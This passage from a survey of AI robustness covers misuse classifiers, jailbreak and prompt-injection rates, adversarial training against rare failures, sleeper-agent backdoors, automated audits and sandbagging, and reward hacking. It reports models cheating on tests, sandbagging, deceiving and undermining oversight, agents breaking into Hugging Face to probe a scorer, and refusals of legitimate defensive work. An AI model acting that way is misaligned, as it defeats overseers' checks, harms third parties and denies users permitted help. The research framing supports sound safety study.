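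The scale suits decisions about a single release but would be a poor measure of progress, because what attackers "can already do" includes what they can do with other AI models. As those models improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower rating, even though the safeguard is no stronger and the world is more dangerous.

### Why cyber is harder to screen than biology

The Fable 5 dispute arose over a request that defenders make every day. Programmers who want to fix a flaw and criminals who want to exploit it both have to find it first, so they may make the same request, and the classifier has little other evidence of their intent. Misuse is easier to block in biology, as Greenblatt expected, because a company can refuse a wide range of requests related to the dangerous material and annoy fewer customers.

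Misuse safeguards still annoy some users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures written by working biologists. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. If that adjustment leaves out the questions Astra refused, the model refused nearly a quarter of the test. The same test shows why OpenAI is cautious, since a human expert at the 80th percentile scores 36%.

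Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden on cyber defenders. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and professionals can apply for an exemption from some restrictions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also made the classifiers intervene less often. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card, reports that they stopped 5% of attempts on one benchmark, down from 42%. Measures of robustness hardly changed. If those measures were tracking the right thing, many of the earlier refusals did not improve security.

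Exemptions only help people who arrange them before they need them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Mowshowitz understood from reports that Hugging Face tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and was surprised that it had not obtained an exemption.

OpenAI put more of its effort into the model itself. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the tests leave out the classifiers, so they measure refusal training alone. This is a large advance on the 2025 prototype, where refusal training made almost no difference.

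Some of the gap between the two OpenAI models may come from the choice of tests. The system card's fixed set contains prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, as OpenAI acknowledges. As a check, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also ran attackers that adjust to the model's replies over a long conversation, and it counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra beat earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence than the result on the fixed set.

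Refusing 91.5% of attacks would be far from enough by itself, since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, monitoring across conversations and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work. By choosing the users, OpenAI doesn't have to tell a defender's question from an attacker's, but most defenders are left without the strongest tool. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wants.

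The newest models can be much easier to manipulate outside the areas that companies have chosen to protect. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that in November 2026 the AI evaluation firm Vals tested whether commercial models would pick out military targets in simulated drone footage. After a simple change in how the researchers described the task, Astra marked at least one target in 92% of responses, up from 6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 82%, up from 36%. In one experiment, altered images cut the refusal rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from about 90% to 20%.

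No classifier blocked any of Vals's requests. The figures measure whether a model marked a target, not whether it chose correctly, so they don't show that the models would be useful in a real attack. Anthropic responded that such use breaks its rules and that it was developing further safeguards. Astra had done well against jailbreaks that asked for help with hacking, but the training behind that result evidently did not protect it here. Each new area may need its own rules and training data before a company can claim to have protected it.

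### Prompt injection of agents

In a prompt injection the attacker is usually not the user, so banning the user's account would punish the victim. Screening for dangerous subjects doesn't help much either, because the attacker may want something as ordinary as a payment or a forwarded file.

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

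The internal figure averages over individual attempts, while Gray Swan's allows the attacker 15 attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would have. Even at a 0.21% failure rate, an attacker who could place 1,000 injections in an agent's path would have about an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming failures are independent.

Older figures came from too many different tests to show a trend. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 96% of injections in Anthropic's tests, or 99.4% with extra safeguards, while Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the injections it tried. VentureBeat points out that the attacks and the measures differed.

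The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate instructions from data, according to SuperAlign. OpenAI describes Astra as its most robust model to prompt injection so far. It says Astra scored 99.99% and "saturated" a test in which users try to override a developer's instructions, but this claim covers only that test. Anthropic's view that full robustness is probably impossible was about jailbreaks, but the reason for pessimism is similar, because in both cases the attacker can write anything.

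### What the published results cannot show

Anthropic's papers on its classifiers and OpenAI's system card for Astra don't give the number of serious misuse attempts that the safeguards have stopped. Counting refusals would not provide that number. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to build a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those while refusing 0.05% of all traffic. It would refuse 500 of every million conversations, and only about one of those would be a real attempt. With ten times as many attackers, it would refuse about 509, an increase too small to notice.

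Missed attacks are even harder to count, because criminals and intelligence agencies, unlike testers paid to report jailbreaks, have every reason to keep theirs secret. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and so had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The results also depend on which questions the developer chooses. In the 2025 programme, the hardest of the ten questions was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different set could have made the same system look much better or worse.

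Outsiders have checked only part of this record. The UK institute's results are independent, and Gray Swan and Vals ran their own attacks, but Anthropic and OpenAI measured their refusal rates and most of their success rates themselves. The public also can't repeat many of these tests, because the questions are secret and companies withhold details of their safeguards to protect them.

O'Gara's proposed experiment, in which researchers hide malicious queries among ordinary traffic, would fill some of these gaps. If outside testers sent the queries from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who review alerts, the company would learn what share of them its whole system catches. The test would cover monitoring and bans, which most jailbreak tests leave out.

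## Adversarial training against rare catastrophic failures

Misuse safeguards protect against users with bad intentions. Some alignment researchers worried more about a powerful AI system that behaves well almost all the time and then does something disastrous with no attacker involved. They hoped adversarial training could find and remove such rare failures before deployment.

In February 2018, Paul Christiano argued that a powerful system had to avoid failing too badly, even in new situations or with a tiny probability, because it might quickly cause irreversible damage. He thought this was so difficult that it was one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with the methods of the time might be impossible.

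### Malign and benign failures

Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Shah and Shlegeris later made much the same distinction between mistakes and bad aims.

Christiano wanted to eliminate only malign failures, in which a system works against people. This makes the problem easier, because a system might be able to avoid such failures in every situation even though it can't handle every situation well. He admitted that an ordinary mistake could lead to a malign failure. If a system guesses slightly wrong about what people want and then searches for the plan that best fits its guess, it can end up competently pursuing the wrong goal. He hoped to avoid this by training systems to accept human correction instead of acting on their best guess about human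 values.

Of the three approaches Christiano discussed, the closest to existing robustness research was adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that would cause a catastrophe. The main difficulty is that the adversary will miss some. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so an adversary that finds failures one after another would find 23 in its first year and only ten more by the end of a thousand years. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so a deployed system will meet situations that the adversary never reached.

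The second approach was verification, which means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Such a proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write down. Christiano suggested training a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer and using it as the definition. Developers could then try to prove that a faster system never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic.

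The third approach was transparency, which means examining a system's internal workings. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from watching the humans work that they will always solve the problems faithfully. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape. Christiano thought transparency would work better for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence, and training makes a part of a system intelligent only if that part does something during training. The parts responsible should therefore already be active while the system handles ordinary data, and examiners could look for them then.

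Rohin Shah supported research on all three approaches but doubted that they would give the guarantees Christiano wanted. With adversarial training, developers would need a strong argument that they had found every way the system could fail, and he didn't see where that argument would come from. He expected verification to take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the gap to grow as the environment became more complicated. He thought transparency would make systems safer without guaranteeing anything.

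Christiano replied that the effort verification takes depends on what developers want to prove. If a property is easy to satisfy and the system's main task is hard, checking the property might add little to the effort of training. This is reasonable if "never work against people" is an easy property, but it doesn't answer Shah's point about adversarial training. An adversary that finds no failures may have missed some, even if the system could easily have behaved well.

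### Describing an input instead of producing it

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, gives an example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who saw them could check them with a single multiplication. Suppose a system with bad aims behaves well until its input contains these primes. No adversary can trigger the bad behaviour in training, because that would require factoring the number. If somebody publishes the primes years later, the deployed system may see them.

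Christiano's proposed solution, which Hubinger developed, was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how likely the system is to behave unacceptably on such inputs, and training penalises the system accordingly. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable.

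The adversary could cheat by describing "inputs that make the system want to kill everyone", which no system could be trained to handle well. Hubinger deals with this by weighting each description by the chance that it will apply in deployment. If α is a description, the risk is approximately

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear in an input, and a 90% chance that the system will misbehave if they do. The estimated risk is then 0.9%, and the overseer can calculate it without factoring anything. The description about killing everyone causes no problem if the overseer is confident that no such inputs will occur.

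The overseer can't get the 90% figure by running the system, though. It has to understand the system's internal workings well enough to predict behaviour it cannot observe, so Hubinger concluded that the whole proposal depended on transparency. If the overseer can't see how a system works, it should remain uncertain about it, and training should keep penalising the system. The hardest condition to meet is that there must be a capable system the overseer can understand well enough to become confident in.

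The overseer also has to be capable enough. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* notes that the adversary should be more capable than the agent it tests, or it will miss some of the situations where the agent goes wrong. Hubinger's plan was to build the overseer from the system itself, with human help and more computation, but if the system had bad aims, the overseer might share them. Hubinger suggested using an earlier version that developers already trust, which would work only if they catch the problem before the system learns to deceive that version.

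### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research tried ordinary adversarial training on a toy version of the problem, a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The team used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes and wanted the system never to write a sentence that introduced an injury to a person or animal. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut to count, and illness and death counted too.

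A language model trained on fan fiction wrote the sentences. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored too high and tried another. Contractors had labelled 166,210 examples to train the first classifier. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
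- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote 4,904 examples with software that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

People had to check every example, because no program could reliably determine whether a sentence described an injury. This made the task more realistic and more expensive. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the adversary, but its examples had little variety, and many were harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly flagged.

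The final classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%, a very cautious threshold that also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Filtering hardly reduced the quality of the stories. Raters comparing filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| System | Outputs with an injury | Time to find a failure by hand | Time with the software |
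|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.4% | – | – |
| Filter before adversarial training | 0.003% | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Filter after adversarial training | 0.002% | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter cut the rate of injuries by a factor of about 800 before any adversarial training, mostly because of the cautious threshold. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system loses little by discarding half the continuations it generates. A threshold this cautious will not always be possible, because a system with only one good course of action has no good alternative if the filter rejects it.

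Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to beat the classifier. After training, the 95% confidence interval was 31 to 67 minutes for attacks by hand and 24 to 29 minutes for attacks with the software, so the estimate for attacks by hand is much less certain. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final version usually worked on the earlier ones too, so training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

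A doubling is small for a system that is supposed never to fail, since someone with the software could still find a failure in less than half an hour. One reader of Redwood's first announcement wrote that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. The experiment supports adversarial testing more strongly than adversarial training. A contractor with the software could find a failure of the original filter for about $8. Redwood estimated that finding one by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 examples, which would cost about $10,000.

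### Why the experiment fell short

Redwood's first announcement, in May 2022, presented the results as progress. In September, the team's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the announcement's tone had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples or eliminated the most blatant failures. After about 40 minutes with the software, a team member got the final classifier to accept a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which it gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

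The team suspected that it had trained the classifier on the wrong failures. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Training on such hints was unlikely to make the classifier much better at catching explicit injuries, such as exploding eyes.

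The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the software. Many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. More frequent updates would have blocked those tricks sooner and forced contractors to look for others. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, it had learned to flag text that looked like a contractor's rewrite without getting better at detecting injuries in other text.

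The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and a later check found that it had failed to learn even from the attacks it was trained on. At a threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of the rewritten examples held back for validation as non-injurious, although people had labelled most such examples injurious. A larger model would probably have done better, but Redwood thought this would have taught the team little about alignment. In Christiano's terms, the failures were benign. The classifier missed injuries because it didn't understand the text, whereas the catastrophes that worried the team, such as an AI system feeding false data to its operators, take skill. Redwood wanted future experiments to use failures that only a competent model could produce, because a model that competent should also be able to learn to avoid them.

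Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" in a podcast interview, Filan's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He also explained why the team had measured both random failures and how long attacks took. A system that hides bad aims during training could wait to misbehave until it sees a clear sign that it has been deployed, and searching for attacks is a way to look for such signs. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing and fail only during the much longer period of use. Catching that requires measuring very low failure rates on ordinary inputs.

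Redwood still regarded adversarial training as one of the most promising methods for high-stakes problems and planned to continue on simpler tasks that a program could check. It did not consider the project proof that the method fails, because better choices might have produced a better result. But the experiment counts against the hope that a team could get very high reliability from a first serious attempt, even on a task most people would find easy.

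### What clean tests can show

Measuring very low failure rates takes a lot of tests. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand tests, that limit is about three in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. At Redwood's labelling costs, three million tests would cost around $1 million.

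Redwood's test was too small to show much about adversarial training. The final classifier accepted roughly 74,000 of the 100,033 sentences in the test set. Even if none had contained an injury, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about 0.004% on the failure rate, which is higher than the estimate for the filter before adversarial training. Each version of the classifier missed two or three injuries out of 2,447. Adversarial training may have reduced random failures somewhat without the test detecting it.

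Hubinger's post contains a related calculation about deployment. Suppose a system has passed m tests, and developers started with no idea of its failure rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that it fails at least once in its next n uses is

n / (m + n + 1).

If developers find no failures in testing and then use the system as many times as they tested it, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 clean tests for every use, or 99 billion tests for a product that handles a billion requests, which is impractical. Hubinger calls his starting assumption about the failure rate conservative, since developers usually have some reason to expect a low one. He adds that far fewer tests are needed if a catastrophe takes more than one failure. With 99 tests per use, the chance of two or more failures is only about 0.01%. This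 is a good reason to add other safeguards around a system instead of trying to make the system perfect.

Both calculations assume that the system fails as often in tests as in real use. A system that can tell when it is being tested breaks that assumption, and then no number of passed tests will show how it behaves in real use.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without running millions of tests. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, tested several methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The most successful was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. If a test makes a risky kind of input a thousand times more common than it really is, each failure on such an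 input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method beat plain random sampling, but Wu and Hilton tested it on very small language models, and the "failure" was just the choice of a particular token.

Anthropic researchers studied a setting closer to real deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query in a limited set, they estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful response. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of queries. They reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power.

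This helps with failures that become gradually more likely as queries get more unusual. It would not help with a system that fails only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, because the tested queries would give no evidence of what it does then.

### Hidden behaviour that survives training

In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and a large group of colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a behaviour of that kind. For *Sleeper Agents*, they trained language models to behave badly when a particular signal appeared in the prompt and well otherwise. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training.

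The bad behaviour often survived training meant to remove it, especially in the largest models. During adversarial training, attackers found prompts that produced the behaviour without the signal that normally triggered it, and the researchers trained the model not to misbehave on those prompts. The model stopped misbehaving on them but still misbehaved when it saw the real signal. Training had taught it to distinguish the signal from imitations more accurately. A developer who saw only the attackers' results would have concluded that the training had worked.

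This is a more serious version of the problem Redwood suspected in its classifier. In both cases, training may fix the behaviour only on the attacks that people find, but Redwood's classifier had no hidden rule that training could make more precise.

The experiment shows that if a model acquired such a behaviour, adversarial training could not be relied on to remove it and might make it harder to find. It does not show that ordinary training would produce the behaviour, because the researchers planted it themselves. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported that a simple probe of the models' activations could predict very accurately when they were about to misbehave. That supports Hubinger's earlier emphasis on transparency, but deliberately planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect in a model's activations.

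Latent adversarial training searches for damaging changes to a model's activations, and is one way to train against a harmful behaviour when the signal that triggers it is unknown. It puts part of Hubinger's 2019 proposal into practice, since a change to the activations can stand in for an input that nobody knows how to write. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used the method to remove planted behaviours without knowing what triggered them. Their version also made models more resistant to jailbreaks, with far less computation than an earlier method that searched for damaging text.

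However, the trainers had to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, even if they didn't know what caused it. Someone worried that a model has an unknown goal doesn't have that information. Hubinger had wanted an overseer to judge which situations were likely to occur. Latent adversarial training has no such overseer, and some of the activations it trains against may not correspond to any possible input.

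### Automated searches for misaligned behaviour

Since 2025, language models have become good enough to do much of the searching that Redwood paid contractors to do. In July 2025 Anthropic described AI agents that investigate other models. It tested them on a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

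It is a striking result for an automated system, but a success rate of 42% makes a clean report weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the agents never raise a false alarm. If the agents find nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%.

Repeating the search would help only if the agents failed for different reasons each time. If they all overlook the same kind of goal, the developers learn little from a second search.

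In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open tool that searches for many kinds of bad behaviour at once. One language model holds a long conversation with the tested model, playing its users and simulating its tools. Another scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models of the time and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The search was useful because it turned up behaviour that nobody had specifically asked about, but it could not measure how often the same models would behave this way in ordinary use.

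Searches do worse when a model is hiding something. A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 experiment summarised in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, one team built models that sandbagged, and another tried to tell them apart from models that were simply weak. Neither questioning the models nor using simple methods to examine their internal workings consistently separated the two groups. Further training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the weak models, which could then look as if they had been sandbagging.

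*AuditBench* (2026) tested automated investigators more broadly, on 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours and were trained not to admit it. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Better methods of looking inside models will therefore not necessarily produce better audits.

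None of these results shows high-stakes reliability. Redwood measured a failure rate of about two in 100,000 on a toy task, but people could still find failures within an hour. The planted-behaviour experiments show that a model can keep its worst behaviour through adversarial training, and automated searches still miss many of the problems that researchers plant. The searches can show that a model is unsafe, which is valuable to a developer willing to act on it.

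In 2018, Christiano urged caution about training the model on whatever the search finds, because developers who repeatedly train away the failures they can see and understand may be left with the ones they can't. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project before continuing.

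## Whether AI systems exploit the models that supervise them

Goodfellow argued in 2017 that training an AI system on a learned reward amounts to an attack on the model that computes the reward. If he was right, robustness matters for alignment even when no person attacks the system. At the time, there was little evidence from training to test his argument.

### FAR.AI's ratings

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extended the argument in 2023 to most known approaches to alignment. Nearly all of them use supervising models to train or check a main system, the one that acts in the world. FAR.AI expected the supervising models to be as easy to fool as other neural networks. The risk that the main system ends up with the wrong aims depends on how well it can fool the supervising model and how much it gains by doing so. FAR.AI gave subjective ratings of both.

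| Approach | Ability to exploit the supervising model | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main example of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model learned from people's choices between answers. The incentive to exploit the reward model is high because training maximises its score. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help human judges, for example by having two AI systems debate a question. This can protect against answers that would fool a person alone, but not against answers that fool both the person and the AI system helping them.

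In imitation learning, a system only learns to match examples of what people did, so it gains nothing from a misleadingly high score. But it ends up little better than the people it copies. Iterated amplification tries to overcome this limit by having an imitating model split hard questions among copies of itself, then training a new model on the combined answers. Such a model is in a good position to find its own weaknesses, but it gets better results by avoiding questions that would confuse its copies.

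Auditing looks safer because the main system isn't trained on the auditor's verdict and may have little information about the tests, but repeated audits may still select a model that passes without being any safer. A company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model that fails one check, and will probably change the training and test again. FAR.AI compared this to researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on one particular test set.

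The main system can exploit its supervisor without being smarter than it. FAR.AI noted that simple algorithms can find adversarial examples for large networks, and that its own adversary began to beat the undefended Go program KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. The word "incentive" can mislead here, because the main system may not intend to fool anyone. In reward learning, exploitation can arise just because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

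### Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

Using a good reward model to choose from more answers can first improve the result and then worsen it. Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes it worthless, and the reward model gives it 11.

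If any of the n answers contains the trick, the reward model picks it. The chance that none does is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of 10n/(n + 1). The average true quality of the chosen answer is therefore

0.999ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1).

| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
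| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

The true quality of the chosen answer peaks when there are about 30 to choose from. With more, the best ordinary answer hardly improves, while the chance of picking one that scores well through a trick keeps growing. The score still rises steadily up to 10,000 answers, so anyone who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality.

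Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then selected or trained language models against the smaller ones. True quality first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of n answers, the gain in quality closely followed

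R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved the model's answers from their original distribution. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

By this formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β would double both the maximum gain and the distance developers could move the model before quality began to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as a steady improvement in robustness. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

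Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and that true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This counts against the fear that more capable systems will always exploit their supervisors more, but the study tested only those two sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

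### Reward models since 2022

Some newer training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality still follows a similar curve under these methods. A model can apparently over-learn the quirks in a set of preferences even when no other model turns them into a score.

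The amount of human feedback also limits how much a better reward model could achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and so raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Its upper limit holds however developers build the reward model, so even a perfectly robust one could not exceed it. But the proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can learn from one answer what makes another good. The limit may therefore be less strict in practice.

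Open reward models are still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit, so size alone does not solve the problem. In one category, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

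### Reward hacking in current systems

Reward hacking now appears in finished systems as well as during training. Much of the evidence comes from programming tasks, where the supervisor is usually a set of automatic tests. The measured rates vary widely. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, and the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, cheated in 13.9% of cases. On *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the rates for seven agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

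Cheating rates measured in different settings do not show that Claude became more prone to cheating between versions 4.5 and 4.6. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that how often a model cheats in one setting does not predict how often it will in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against combining rates from different tests for similar reasons, and treats comparisons within one family of models as more informative. In one such comparison, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant that DeepSeek had trained further by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. We would expect this difference if training on scores teaches a model to look for shortcuts, but it comes from only one pair of models on one test.

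Models still look for shortcuts after the obvious ones are closed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave leading coding models hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment that researchers had secured. Nearly every model tried to get hold of the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked the answers, but it did not test that interpretation. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models.

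In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

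| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Companies and outside testers use such measurements to decide what precautions a model needs, so cheating can damage safety decisions as well as training.

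The Hugging Face break-in shows how far agents may go to satisfy a scorer. The Decoder initially reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents believed that another model would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they looked for ways to satisfy that model. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check.

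This is much closer to deliberate manipulation than anything Gao and colleagues could study in 2022. The agents reasoned about a supervising model and tried to mislead it, even though it gave them no training signal in that test. The conclusion about motive is still tentative, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". This is also only one incident, although The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

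Together, these results support the general claim that AI systems trained on scores exploit weaknesses in whatever produces the scores. They give less support to adversarial robustness research, because many of the weaknesses were in test programs or badly secured environments. Making a neural network harder to fool would not fix a test that reveals its answers.

### Clearer tasks and fresh human judgments

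Perhaps developers should give AI systems better tasks instead of more robust supervisors. This would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received, by mistake, a task they could not complete honestly. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

Telling a model the purpose of a task does little to reduce cheating, though. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results reduced cheating by about 6 percentage points, from a base rate above 50%. If *Coding or Cheating?* is right about where the habit comes from, developers would do better to fix the training tasks before the model learns to look for shortcuts. Fixing them is mostly careful engineering, and it works best where a program can check the result. It helps little with tasks such as giving good advice, where developers need a learned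 judge because nobody can write the standard down.

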